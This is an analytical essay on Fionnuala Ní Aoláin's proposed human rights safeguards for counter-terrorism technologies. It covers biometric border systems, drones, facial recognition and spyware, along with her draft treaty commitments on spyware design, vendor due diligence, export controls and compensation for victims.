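# Fionnuala Ní Aoláin's proposed safeguards for security technologies

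## The reports, the problem they describe and the three legal tests

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin is an Irish law professor who has taught at the University of Minnesota and Queen's University Belfast. From 2017 to October 2023 she was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism. The UN Human Rights Council appoints Special Rapporteurs, who are unpaid independent experts. They can investigate and make recommendations but cannot bind states. In that role she proposed safeguards for technologies that governments adopt in the name of security: biometric identification, drones, artificial intelligence and spyware, which is software that secretly enters a device or network and gives its operator access to the data there. Some safeguards are legal, such as independent oversight of intelligence agencies. Others would govern how a product works or who a company may sell it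 to.

Most of the proposals come from three texts. In *Use of Biometric Data to Identify Terrorists*, Huszti-Orbán and Ní Aoláin (2020) examined the collection, storage, processing and sharing of fingerprints, face images and DNA, and argued that a state must justify each stage separately. Krisztina Huszti-Orbán, the lead author, was Ní Aoláin's senior legal adviser. The demand for human rights assessments before and after a state deploys a biometric tool comes from this study, as does the rule that authorities delete data once they can no longer justify keeping it.

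The broadest of the texts is *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies*, a report that Ní Aoláin (2023) wrote for the Human Rights Council. It covers all four technologies and makes recommendations to states, UN bodies and companies. In it she calls for technically capable intelligence oversight, moratoriums on some tools and an end to national security exclusions in AI law. Her spyware paper, *Global Regulation of the Counter-Terrorism Spyware Technology Trade* (2023), followed in April. It describes the harm spyware does and the failure of existing rules to prevent it, then offers seven draft commitments for a treaty, which she had also annexed to the Human Rights Council report.

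The effect of this work depends on governments. Between 2021 and early 2023, Ní Aoláin sent reviews of counter-terrorism legislation to 21 states and the European Union, none of which had to act on them. She visited the Guantánamo Bay detention site in February 2023 after the US government invited her. The job is part-time, and Huszti-Orbán and Ní Aoláin complained that it came without the budget or staff for its share of the UN's counter-terrorism coordination.

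### Three trends and a missing definition

Ní Aoláin's 2023 report centers on three trends. Governments cite terrorism to justify high-risk technology as an exceptional measure. States, companies and UN bodies develop and pass on that technology without consistent human rights analysis. The technology then moves from exceptional to everyday use.

Legislators often respond to the appeal to exceptional need by exempting security uses when they regulate a technology, so the rules are weakest where the state's coercive power is greatest. The spyware paper gives European data protection law as an example. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to police and criminal justice authorities, and the weaker directive that does apply to them does not cover national security. Ní Aoláin points out that a person under surveillance on security grounds can therefore lose the ordinary right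 to see and correct the data an agency holds.

The 2020 study includes an example of the missing analysis. The International Organization for Migration, a UN-linked agency, supplies a border system called MIDAS to at least 20 countries, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa. Huszti-Orbán and Ní Aoláin found no mention of human rights in any of the public documents on MIDAS that they consulted, although the agency says elsewhere that it promotes responsible use of biometrics. Public documents are weak evidence of what happens inside an agency, but these do suggest that nobody thought the governments receiving the system needed to read about its risks.

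The 2023 report relies on police drones to show counter-terrorism technology spreading into ordinary life. Ní Aoláin counts at least 40 police forces using them in the United Kingdom and more than 1,000 departments in the United States, where a 2016 aviation rule opened civilian airspace. These numbers show that drones spread but give little evidence of why, since cheap hardware and the aviation rule could explain much of the growth without counter-terrorism. The pandemic is a better example. Huszti-Orbán and Ní Aoláin point to countries that used counter-terrorism tools for public health, citing Israel's tracking of coronavirus carriers' locations.

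Ní Aoláin sees one legal gap behind all three trends. States have never agreed on an international definition of terrorism, so each writes its own, and in the spyware paper she calls the result a legal and normative "black hole". A government that can label a protest movement terrorist can claim the exceptional justification whenever it likes. Vague definitions of who poses a risk also let an operation grow past its originally announced limits. Her texts are less explicit about the link to missing human rights analysis, but it can easily be inferred. An assessment has to measure a technology against an aim, which it cannot do if the aim has no fixed content. She has promoted a tightly worded model definition, which few states have adopted.

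Defining "terrorism" would probably help less than she implies. In 2021 the English High Court accepted evidence that someone had used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, in a dispute between the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and his former wife about their children. No definition of terrorism would have prevented that. Governments can also invoke "national security" instead, a term that is at least as vague. The lack of a definition does more to explain how states justify acquiring these tools than how they use them.

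### Legality, necessity and proportionality

Ní Aoláin judges the tools by tests that human rights courts and UN bodies already use. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The right is not absolute, but a state's interference is lawful only if it passes every test that Ní Aoláin sets out in the spyware paper.

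Legality requires a clear law that authorises the measure and limits official discretion. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, requires "precise criteria" and rules out "unfettered discretion". A statute that let an agency monitor anyone it considered a threat would fail because it would set no criterion for officials to apply or courts to check. Huszti-Orbán and Ní Aoláin add, from European case law, that people must be able to find the law and reasonably foresee when the authorities may use it. The law must also contain safeguards against abuse.

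The measure must also serve a legitimate aim. Article 17 does not list legitimate aims, but the Committee interprets it as requiring one, and preventing terrorism clearly qualifies. A general reference to national security is not enough by itself, nor is wanting a biometric database.

A measure is necessary if the state needs it for that aim and it is the least intrusive means that might achieve it. If a suspect's call records would answer an investigator's question, taking over the suspect's phone is unnecessary. Ní Aoláin acknowledges that she takes the "least intrusive" formula from another context, the Committee's guidance on freedom of movement.

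Proportionality weighs the harm to rights against the benefit. Ní Aoláin specifies the "actual benefit" of the measure, so on a strict reading an agency needs evidence of what a tool does and cannot rely on what it might do in principle. The restriction must also leave the essence of the right intact. The Committee explains this in terms of norm and exception. Privacy must remain the norm and surveillance the exception, and a programme that routinely monitors everybody reverses this.

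Spyware is hard to judge by these tests because it looks targeted. Earlier criticism of digital surveillance mostly concerned bulk programmes that collected the communications of whole populations, whereas an agency using spyware chooses a person. Ní Aoláin argues that choosing a person does little to satisfy the tests if the software then takes everything on the phone, including messages from contacts whom nobody suspects. Much of that material will have no bearing on the investigation, so taking it cannot be necessary. Secrecy adds to the problem because, although an agency may have a sound internal reason for an operation, outsiders cannot establish that it stayed within the law unless they can examine how it used the spyware.

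She gives privacy particular weight by calling it a "gateway" right, because the protection of other rights depends on it. The spyware paper gives examples. Szabolcs Panyi, a Hungarian investigative journalist and a target of surveillance, feared that sources would stop talking to him, which makes an intrusion on privacy a restriction on the press as well. The Saudi activist Omar Abdulaziz alleges in an Israeli court that Saudi authorities monitored his communications to gather intelligence on the journalist Jamal Khashoggi before Khashoggi's murder in 2018. That case concerns the right to life, which a state may not suspend even in an emergency. Privacy itself can still be limited, but a court that considers only the embarrassment of having one's messages read will underestimate the harm.

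### Resolution 2396 and border biometrics

The same tests apply to whole systems, and Ní Aoláin's main example is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2396 (2017)*. The Council adopted it unanimously on 21 December 2017 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its requirements binding on all 193 member states. Paragraph 15 requires them to "develop and implement systems to collect biometric data" in order to identify terrorists, including "foreign terrorist fighters", the UN's term for people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. The Council had previously only encouraged states to send such data to INTERPOL (in 2014) and called on them to share it (in 2016). The United States proposed the resolution 23 days before the vote, and Huszti-Orbán and Ní Aoláin found no indication that anyone assessed its effect on human rights in that time.

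Ní Aoláin objects to the scale of the Council's response. She argues that fighters moving out of Iraq and Syria were a specific regional threat, and that the Council responded with a mandate to collect biometric data from "every human crossing a border on the planet".

Paragraph 15 requires systems and names their purpose, but it does not say they must collect nearly everyone's data. The trade publication Biometric Update, in *UN Security Council Resolution calls for biometrics collection to stop terrorist travel*, read it as covering data "from suspected terrorists" only. Ní Aoláin's reading is more realistic in practice, because a border officer cannot use fingerprints to find an unknown suspect in a queue without fingerprinting everyone in it. Guidance that member states negotiated in 2018 recommends comparing the biometrics of people who enter, leave or seek residence with national and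 international databases. That guidance is not binding, so the near-universal collection she objects to comes more from how states carry out the resolution than from its wording.

Paragraph 15 of the resolution also requires states to build their systems in compliance with domestic law and international human rights law, and Huszti-Orbán and Ní Aoláin count 19 references to international human rights law in the resolution. No government can fairly claim that the Council ordered it to ignore the tests. But they object that the references lack detail and that the Council set up nothing to monitor the effects. They also worry that governments will assume a binding order settles whether a system is necessary, and skip their own assessments. By their account, roughly one third of the world's jurisdictions lack adequate privacy protection in law and practice, so compliance with domestic law does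 little to protect people there. In those places a biometric system is likely to fail the legality test before anyone considers the size of the threat.

The 2023 report is wrong, or at best misleading, about the size of the problem. Ní Aoláin writes that intelligence services in 2014 indicated the movement of "(potentially) hundreds" of fighters. But in the UN Security Council's record of its meeting on 28 November 2017, a UN official reports that over 40,000 fighters from more than 110 countries may at one stage have travelled to Syria and Iraq. That is about a hundred times her figure. "Regional" is also a poor description of the problem, because only the fighters' destination was regional.

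The larger number, 40,000, is a cumulative estimate of people going in, and that flow had fallen significantly by late 2017, according to a United Nations summary of the same meeting. Border screening under the new resolution mainly concerned people coming out. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported from the briefing that some 5,600 had returned home, to 33 countries, or about one in seven of those who may have gone. Even 40,000 is a tiny share of the people who cross borders in a year.

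Her proportionality argument still holds after the correction, but it has to rest on the technology's limited benefit instead of on a small head count. The best evidence for it comes from the UN's own counter-terrorism chief, who said in *Statement of Mr. Vladimir Voronkov* (Voronkov, 2017) that returnees had not yet appeared in large numbers and that extremists who had never travelled to the conflict zone were behind the higher pace of attacks in Europe that year. Fingerprint scanners at airports do nothing to stop attacks by people who never travelled there.

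The 2023 report does not really answer one argument for worldwide screening, which is that people can avoid checks by travelling through countries that lack them. Fewer than 60 states required airlines to send passenger details ahead of arrival, according to the United Nations' *Major challenges remain, Executive Director of CTED tells Security Council* (2017). The United States welcomed the resolution because "all countries, not just a few" would now collect passenger data and biometrics (UN Security Council, *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts*, 2017). If the aim is to catch people who choose their routes, worldwide coverage is arguably necessary. It is unclear whether it catches enough of them to justify the intrusion, and Ní Aoláin notes that accurate global figures on fighters' border crossings still did not exist in 2023. The lack of figures weakens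 the governments' case more than hers, because under these tests the state has to demonstrate necessity and proportionality.

Much then depends on what happens to the data after the traveller has walked through. Huszti-Orbán and Ní Aoláin report that the United States and its closest intelligence partners keep travellers' photographs and fingerprints for up to 75 years. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held that the United Kingdom had violated the right to privacy by indiscriminately keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people it had suspected but never convicted. The ruling concerned police files and binds only European states, but a tourist's claim seems no weaker than a former suspect's. Stored data can also change hands. When coalition forces left Afghanistan in 2021, the Taliban gained access to biometric devices that American troops had left behind. A border post that checked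 a face against a passport chip and a watch list, then discarded the image, would have a reasonable chance of passing all the tests, and paragraph 15 does not appear to stop a state from building one.

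## Which technologies she would ban, suspend or redesign

Much of what Ní Aoláin proposes depends on whether a technology can be built or used within legal limits. She would ban autonomous weapons and any spyware that lacks certain features. She would suspend facial recognition in public places and the transfer of surveillance tools until states meet certain conditions. She would allow armed drones under strict rules.

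### Autonomous weapons and armed drones

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human deciding on each strike. In her 2023 report, Ní Aoláin repeats a 2018 call by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for a global ban, and sets no conditions for lifting it. This is her most severe position but also her least developed, since she neither defines the weapons nor argues for the ban, and leaves it out of the numbered recommendations at the end of the report. By then, governments had discussed these weapons at the UN for almost a decade without agreeing on a treaty. Later in 2023, Guterres set 2026 as the target for one.

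She says far more about armed drones with human operators. She disputes the legality of lethal drone strikes abroad and fears that many are arbitrary killings, which human rights law forbids even in wartime. She recommends that states strictly observe existing law and that robust oversight cover any domestic use, whatever form the drones take, but she does not ask states to give them up. She does not explain why she would ban autonomous weapons but only regulate these drones, though a likely reason is that her rules can be applied only when there is a human decision to examine.

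The rules cover what happens before, during and after an operation. Police must plan the use of a dangerous drone in advance, rather than send one whenever officers prefer. Ní Aoláin takes this from *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), in which the European Court of Human Rights examined how the authorities had planned and controlled an operation, as well as the actions of the agents who used force. Any action that risks death or serious injury must be "strictly necessary in view of the threat posed", in the words of the UN Human Rights Committee. Afterwards, the state must investigate promptly, thoroughly and independently, and let the public and victims' families scrutinise the investigation.

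These rules would apply to much more than missiles. French manufacturers sell police drones that can carry up to 18 tear gas grenades, and a South African company makes one that fires pepper spray and solid pellets. Calling such a drone "non-lethal" would not exempt it, because the duties depend on the risk of serious injury. But the rules would do nothing about armed groups. At least 20 have reportedly obtained drones, and none is likely to carry out duties such as holding an independent inquiry.

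### Facial recognition and surveillance exports

Remote biometric recognition identifies people at a distance, for example when a camera network compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Ní Aoláin wants a moratorium on its use in public spaces "at least until" the responsible authorities can demonstrate that it complies with privacy and data protection standards, has no significant accuracy problems, and does not discriminate. States must also first put in place a further list of safeguards from an earlier UN report.

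The accuracy condition is hard to meet in a crowd. If a system wrongly matches one person in a thousand, it will produce about 50 false alarms a day at a station with 50,000 daily passengers, probably far more than the number of wanted people who pass through. Better software could solve that problem, but a flawless system could identify everyone at a protest, so protection depends mainly on the privacy condition. Ní Aoláin does not say who would decide when the authorities have met it. The EU's AI Act has restricted live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025, but it allows exceptions that her moratorium does not.

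In the body of her 2023 report, Ní Aoláin agrees with calls to suspend all transfers of surveillance technology while states work out rules for the trade. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and several Special Rapporteurs had made that call in 2021, and Costa Rica became the first state to join it in April 2022. In her numbered recommendations, she proposes more narrowly that states suspend cooperation that passes high-risk technology to countries with "poor to chronic records" of human rights violations. She would judge those records by UN resolutions and the findings of UN treaty bodies.

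The narrow version would probably leave much of the abuse untouched. In *Regulating Commercial Spyware*, the law professor Asaf Lubin (2023) quotes a European Parliament inquiry which found that EU governments had used spyware on their own citizens for political purposes and to cover up corruption. Few of those governments would appear on a list of chronic violators.

### Draft commitment 1: spyware that can be limited and checked

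Ní Aoláin tackles that problem in the spyware paper by regulating the product as well as the buyer. Under the first of her draft commitments, each state that signed the treaty would have two years to prohibit companies based there from making or selling spyware that lacks any of four features:

- The operator must select the types of data to monitor, because the tool may not open everything automatically.
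- The operator must also select any of the target's contacts whose data the tool will collect.
- The tool must contain mechanisms to prevent harmful use, such as flagging systems and "kill switches" for apparent misuse.
- The tool must keep a permanent log that nobody can edit, showing what the operator did, when, and what data he or she changed. The log must also identify the producer and the customer.

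Letting officers select which data and contacts to copy from a phone helps them meet the requirements of necessity and proportionality. A tool that automatically copies the whole phone cannot meet them. It copies even a suspect's messages to a lawyer, and Ní Aoláin doubts that any regulation could make its use lawful. Officers who are given a choice can still select everything, but a judge can then compare what they selected with the warrant.

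The log protects the right to a fair trial and the right to a remedy. Spyware can add, alter and delete files as well as read them, so without a record a court cannot tell whether evidence from an infected phone is genuine. Victims also need to know whom to sue, so Ní Aoláin wants the record to include an identifier or watermark that would let a judge trace the customer and order it to hand over the log.

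She gives no separate legal reason for requiring flagging systems and kill switches, an idea she takes from David Kaye, a former Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression. Their obvious use is to stop a violation while it is happening, whereas a log can only document it. The March version of the draft commitments, annexed to her Human Rights Council report, includes the other three requirements but not this one, and she does not explain the difference. A product without a kill switch could be legal under that version but would be illegal under the April one.

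Suppose that police investigating bribery obtain a warrant to read a journalist's messages with one official. They infect her phone, and prosecutors later charge her on the strength of a document found on it. What a judge could establish would depend on the tool:

| Question for the judge | Tool without the features | Tool with the features |
|---|---|---|
| Who infected the phone? | Forensic traces may reveal the brand of spyware, but probably not the agency | The identifier leads to the vendor and the police force that bought it |
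| What did the police take? | Possibly everything, with no record of what they read | Messages with the official and, from the ninth day, her location |
| Did they obey the warrant? | Copying the whole phone would breach it, but nobody can show what they copied | No, because it did not cover her location |
| Did they plant the document? | The judge cannot rule it out | The log shows that the operator added no files |

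A flagging system might have stopped the police on the ninth day, but only if someone had first entered the warrant's limits into it, which the draft does not require.

### What the Princess Haya case shows about vendors

The best evidence that vendors can restrict their products comes from the use of Pegasus against Princess Haya, the Emirati prime minister's former wife, and her lawyer. Ní Aoláin says NSO Group noticed this and notified the princess's representatives, and within hours had changed Pegasus so that it no longer worked against UK-registered phone numbers. American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand numbers are also excluded.

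NSO could evidently detect a suspicious operation and restrict its product quickly, so a kill switch is plausible. But blocking whole countries is a crude version of one, because it stops both lawful and unlawful surveillance in five countries and doesn't protect targets elsewhere, such as a journalist in Hungary or a priest in Togo. It also provides little evidence about whether a vendor could make an operator choose between collecting messages and collecting photographs.

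Misuse is much harder to recognise than a country code. NSO told the European Parliament in 2022 that states use Pegasus against 12,000 to 13,000 people a year. Someone would have to review any alerts set off by those operations, and the draft does not specify who. Many intelligence agencies would refuse to let the vendor do it, because a private and often foreign company would then learn whom they are watching. If the agency reviews its own alerts, the people misusing the tool may be the ones who receive the warning.

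### Whether anyone could trust the log

In June 2025, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, published the most direct criticism of these design rules in *Spyware and state abuse*. EDRi lists the four features and rejects them, arguing that no technology with these features exists, that it is "technically and practically infeasible", and that it would require trusting people who work in secret. EDRi adds that neither vendors nor states have an incentive to build it.

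EDRi asserts that the features are infeasible but does not demonstrate this. Its own definition of spyware covers tools with only limited access to a device, and if such tools can exist, selecting data types is not impossible. The opposite view is no better supported. In *Bringing Technology Back into Spyware Regulations* (2025), Amit Sheniak maintains that engineers can design surveillance tools to stay within limits if governments specify those limits clearly, but the source he cites for this is a 1994 document on how the internet's domain names work.

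Programmers can make a log that reveals tampering by giving each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain of codes from that point on. This does not help if the agency controls the whole log, because it can rewrite the entries and recalculate every code. The tool would therefore have to send the codes regularly to someone outside the agency, such as a court. Even then, the log would cover only what officers did with that tool and could not show whether they had used another.

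The legal obstacle is probably greater. The European Parliament inquiry, as Lubin quotes it, found that authorities often cite national security when victims ask about their cases, and that others deny having a file or destroy it. A judge can do little with an uneditable log if the agency can withhold it. Ní Aoláin wants courts to compel disclosure, but her draft does not specify where the log is kept or for how long, or forbid agencies from claiming secrecy. With an outside custodian, her log could work well against a police force that answers to independent courts, but it would achieve almost nothing against a secret service that its courts cannot control.

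The identifier might also alert a suspect to police surveillance. Spyware is meant to stay hidden, and many products delete their own traces, but the identifier would have to remain on the phone for a judge to find. Encrypting it so that only a court could read it would hide the customer's name, but perhaps not the infection.

### The case for banning spyware altogether

Ní Aoláin does not rule out a total ban. She presents regulation as either a step towards one or a way to make it unnecessary, and points out that the trade continues while people debate. Kaye went further in October 2022, writing that "no government should have such a tool", though he accepted that a ban would take time to negotiate. He argues that a state can hardly show that it used a tool like Pegasus narrowly, because the tool gives access to contacts, location, keystrokes and video as well as the conversations a wiretap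 would capture.

EDRi wants the EU to prohibit the development, sale, export and use of spyware by anyone, including private individuals who spy on their partners. Its strongest argument is that spyware also harms people whom nobody is targeting. Spyware usually gets into a phone through a software flaw, and a buyer who wants to keep using the flaw has a reason not to report it to the manufacturer, which leaves everyone with the same phone exposed. EDRi cites one dealer's prices of $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. None of Ní Aoláin's four features addresses this harm, since even a perfectly logged and carefully limited tool needs a way into the phone.

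Lubin opposes both a ban and a moratorium. He argues that encryption increasingly prevents police from intercepting messages in transit, and that spyware lets them investigate terrorism and child sexual abuse by reading messages on the phone itself. He accuses supporters of a temporary moratorium of wanting a permanent one, because they never describe spyware that they would accept. He exempts Ní Aoláin from this criticism and calls her paper the most detailed attempt he knows of to describe acceptable spyware. Lubin thanks people at NSO Group for helpful conversations and appears to thank the legal adviser who led the work on her paper, so he is not a complete outsider when he opposes a ban or praises the paper.

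His need for spyware is real, but it justifies only tools that investigators can confine to a case. Sheniak, who also dislikes blanket bans, would grade products by what they can do and still prohibit the most intrusive. That is close to Ní Aoláin's position, except that she uses a single threshold instead of grades.

In practice, her proposal may also be closer to a ban than it looks. If EDRi is right that no existing product has all four features, draft commitment 1 would take every current product off the legal market in the states that signed, and vendors could return only with new ones. The biggest difference is that her commitment binds only companies, whereas EDRi's ban would also cover spyware that a government writes for itself, such as NoviSpy, which Amnesty International found the Serbian authorities using in 2024.

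## Company duties, export controls and compensation for victims

A vendor could build spyware with all four features and still sell it to a government that intends to abuse it. The other six draft commitments deal with who may buy spyware and who compensates victims if it is abused. Ní Aoláin argues for them by reviewing existing controls, which are mostly voluntary or leave governments free to approve almost any sale.

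### The complaints against Trovicor, Gamma and UBS

Human rights treaties bind states, not companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, call on every business to carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out what harm its work may do to people's rights, preventing that harm and accounting for it. Nobody can enforce these principles, and the closest thing to enforcement is a complaints system run under the guidelines for multinational companies of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Fifty governments have adopted those guidelines, which repeat the substance of the Guiding Principles, and each must keep a "national contact point" to hear complaints.

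Ní Aoláin found only three complaints about surveillance in more than 20 years. Campaign groups brought two of them in 2013, alleging that Trovicor in Germany and Gamma International in the United Kingdom had exported surveillance tools to Bahrain, where the authorities used them against activists. Trovicor refused to say whether it had supplied Bahrain, citing commercial confidentiality. The German contact point had no power to make it answer and closed the case. Gamma also refused, so the British contact point could not verify a link to the abuse, but it found that Gamma had no human rights policy and had not carried out appropriate due diligence. Gamma did not reply when the contact point asked in 2015 what it had done about the recommendations.

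The third complaint concerned the Swiss bank UBS's investments in Hikvision, a Chinese company whose systems Chinese authorities use to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The Swiss contact point thought a link between UBS and the abuses was arguable and offered mediation. By December 2021 the talks had reached an impasse, and UBS had not accepted responsibility for the effects of its passive funds.

The two vendors lost nothing by staying silent, because the contact points could not demand documents or impose a penalty. However, three cases are a small sample, and UBS was an investor, not a vendor.

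National law does little to fill the gap. Since 2017, France has required large companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent human rights harm, but most comparable laws only require companies to report. Victims could bring an ordinary negligence claim, but Ní Aoláin gives four reasons why this rarely works. Negligence law mainly covers physical harm. Courts disagree about when a parent company is liable for a subsidiary abroad. Vendors can try to claim the legal immunity of their government customers, and most victims have little evidence of what happened to them.

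### Export licences leave the decision to governments

A government that licenses exports can stop a sale, which no contact point can do. The main international framework is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technology (goods or software with both civilian and military uses). In 2013 they added systems that deliver or control "intrusion software", a category that includes certain spyware. Listed products can still be sold, but most members require an export licence for them, and each decides for itself whether to grant one. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that Wassenaar guidance recommends considering human rights before exporting conventional weapons but contains no equivalent for dual-use goods.

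The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation makes the Wassenaar list binding on member states. Before licensing an export, a government must consider its treaty obligations and the likely end use. Article 5 also allows governments to control unlisted surveillance tools that may be intended for repression, but Bromley and Maletta found no reports of a government or exporter triggering that procedure for a particular sale. A larger gap is that spyware sold within the EU does not need a licence, so the regulation does not cover such sales to the European governments that spied on their own critics.

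Ní Aoláin objects that the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 centres on national security and does not direct officials to consider human rights. She omits a 2020 change to the regulations that allows the Commerce Department to review any licence application on human rights grounds. Because the change does not require such reviews, most of her objection still holds.

Ní Aoláin's best example of official discretion is Britain's sale of bombs and aircraft to Saudi Arabia for its war in Yemen. British rules required the government to refuse arms exports where there was a clear risk of serious violations of the laws of war. Campaigners challenged the sales, and in 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully by not assessing whether past Saudi violations formed a pattern. The government then made the decision again, called the violations "isolated incidents" and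 resumed licensing. The High Court rejected a second challenge in June 2023. Ní Aoláin concludes that governments need a "bright-line rule", but the British rule already required refusal where there was a clear risk. The problem was that the government itself judged the risk, and the courts would not substitute their own view.

Licensing does block some sales. According to EU figures compiled by Bromley and Maletta, member states granted 16 licences for intrusion software systems in 2017 and refused 13. The category can include tools for testing a network's security, so nobody outside government can tell how many refusals stopped spyware. Still, the refusal rate is higher than a reader of the spyware paper would expect.

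Ní Aoláin's 2023 report recommends "robust export control regimes", which is compatible with the spyware paper's view that such regimes are "by themselves insufficient" and its doubt that they can ever prevent abuse. The 2023 report asks states to block a sale whenever there is a risk that the buyer could violate human rights, which is much stricter than asking them to take that risk into account. But even a strict licence depends on what an official knows before the sale, and it provides no remedy for someone whose phone the buyer later infects. The draft commitments add duties that a victim can enforce against the company.

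### Draft commitments 2 to 7

Like the first commitment, these would bind companies based in the signatory states:

- Commitment 2 requires human rights due diligence on the buyer, and on any other end user the company can reasonably foresee. The greater the risk of abuse, the more thorough it must be.
- Commitment 3 allows a sale only if the company can prove that there is "no tangible risk" of the buyer or end user breaching human rights law with the product.
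- Commitment 4 lets the company count a customer's assurances as evidence, but assurances alone do not satisfy its duties.
- Commitment 5 forbids sales to the agencies of any state that has not signed the treaty.
- Commitment 6 lets people sue the company in its home state's ordinary courts if they can show that they are likely to be victims of abuse involving its spyware.
- Commitment 7 entitles them, if they win, to whatever remedies domestic law offers to compensate them adequately.

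The third is the most important because it reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary civil claim, the person suing has to prove that the company did wrong. A spyware victim can rarely do that, because the company holds the contract, the due diligence file and any warnings about the customer. Under Ní Aoláin's scheme, the company has to produce them or lose the case. A court can also order disclosure, a power the German contact point did not have over Trovicor.

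Vendors could fairly complain that they would have to prove a negative about a secretive customer. NSO Group's chief compliance officer told the European Parliament in 2022 that the company checks every customer in advance, but that working from public information "is never going to be enough". This difficulty supports the reversed burden of proof, because a company that cannot find out how an agency will use its product has no good grounds for selling it. The agency is also more likely to open its records to a vendor it needs than to a journalist it has spied on.

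The wording of the test is less satisfactory because it varies. Commitment 3 refers to a "tangible risk", whereas commitment 4 and the explanation in the spyware paper refer to a "real risk". Ní Aoláin does not distinguish between them and probably means the same thing by both. But a vendor's lawyers could argue that a risk is tangible only if there is specific evidence against the particular buyer, so a general lack of judicial control over the buyer's police would not count. "Real risk" would be better because European judges have applied it for decades in deportation cases, where they consider general conditions in a country as well as the individual's circumstances. Read strictly, either phrase would rule out many customers, including some in the EU.

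### A sale to an interior ministry

Suppose a company in one signatory state wants to sell spyware to the interior ministry of another. The minister signs an assurance that police will use it only against terrorists and only with a warrant. The company's due diligence under commitment 2 finds that the ministry bugged an opposition leader three years ago and that judges there have approved every surveillance request since. Commitment 4 allows the company to consider the assurance but not to rely on it alone. To meet commitment 3, the company would need something more, such as a new law or outside inspections. Commitment 5 doesn't prevent the sale, because the buyer's state has signed. The company makes the sale on the basis of the assurance.

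A year later, a laboratory finds the spyware on the phone of a journalist who was investigating the minister. She sues in the company's home courts under commitment 6. The laboratory's findings and her articles should be enough to show that she is a likely victim, and she does not have to prove what the company knew. The company has to justify the sale, and it loses because its own file records the bugging and the compliant judges. She can then claim compensation under commitment 7.

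Her case would be much weaker if the ministry had a clean record when the sale was made and a new minister began the abuse later, because Commitment 3 covers the decision to sell. Ní Aoláin wants vendors to suspend supplies when a customer's guarantees are inadequate, but no clause clearly requires a company to cut off an existing customer, even if its product has a kill switch. A court might treat each renewal or update as a new sale, though it would be safer for the treaty to require this. The treaty should also cover vendors that rent out access to spyware over the internet, which Bromley and Maletta say already complicates export licensing.

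### State immunity, absent states and vendors that move

State immunity generally prevents a country's courts from judging another state without its consent. In 2022, the English High Court allowed Ghanem al-Masarir to proceed with a spyware claim against Saudi Arabia under one of the exceptions, because he alleged physical injury. Someone who has lost only their privacy would not normally qualify for that exception.

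Ní Aoláin avoids part of this problem by making the company the defendant. Vendors argue that they act as agents of foreign governments and so share their immunity. A US appeals court rejected that argument from NSO in November 2021 because the American statute protects foreign states and their official entities, but not private companies. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in January 2023. NSO has used the same argument against claimants in England, and courts elsewhere might accept it. The draft commitments do not rule it out, though adding one clause could.

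A court can decide whether a company should have made a sale without judging the customer, but compensation is a harder problem. Commitment 7 provides compensation for human rights violations that the court finds "to have occurred", and the violator will usually be the foreign government that operated the spyware. Some judges would refuse to make that finding even if the company were the only defendant.

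The treaty would also bind only the states that sign it. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 spyware makers in 18 countries, including 11 in Israel, nine in Italy and five in India. If Israel and India stayed out, more than a third of the makers would fall outside it. *Spyware Out of the Shadows*, a 2023 Just Security article in which the spyware paper's authors defend the plan, accepts that repressive governments will not join. It argues that many vendors choose to live in stable democracies, and that vendors will prefer to trade inside the system if most of those countries and most customers sign.

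The draft creates less pressure to accept its duties than the authors suppose. Commitment 5 stops companies inside the treaty from selling to governments outside it, but nothing stops a signatory government from buying from a company outside. An Israeli vendor could sell to any government without accepting the duties, while its Italian competitor could sell only to signatories. To create the pressure the authors describe, signatories would also have to stop buying from vendors that do not meet the treaty's standards.

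Vendors can also move to other countries. After Wassenaar members agreed controls on intrusion software, the maker of the FinFisher spyware reportedly shifted that work to offices in non-member states. Bromley and Maletta report that other surveillance companies stayed, and one told researchers that being subject to export controls could bring more support from its own government. A parent company could also stay in a signatory state and try to sell through a subsidiary elsewhere. In her explanation of the scheme, Ní Aoláin would make vendors liable for sales by associated companies, but the draft clauses do not mention such companies. When the United States blacklisted the Intellexa and Cytrox spyware companies in 2023, it had to name firms in Greece, Ireland, North Macedonia and Hungary.

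### What governments and courts have done since

Governments have not adopted the treaty. The closest they have come is the Pall Mall Process, which France and the United Kingdom launched in 2024 to address commercial hacking tools. It produced a code of practice for states in April 2025. By September, 26 states had endorsed the code, including the United States, Italy, Greece and Hungary, but not Israel or India. Bromley and Maletta count 43 spyware makers, only 15 of them in the endorsing states.

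Under the code, states should license exports only to a specific end user and for a "defined lawful and legitimate purpose", which is narrower than much existing practice. They should also impose financial and travel restrictions on people responsible for misuse. But for the risk of repression, the code uses the same "take into account" wording that Ní Aoláin criticises in export law. The code is also voluntary, so a victim cannot sue anyone for ignoring it.

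Bromley and Maletta, who thank Ní Aoláin for comments on a draft of their study, see more value in export controls than she does. They agree that licensing applies only when a product crosses a border, but they argue that it creates records of who sells what to whom and gives prosecutors a basis for action. They want governments to publish more of those records and to agree on how to assess the risk of an export. Their case is stronger on oversight than on prevention, because they also report continuing criticism of EU governments for licensing exports to countries with poor human rights records.

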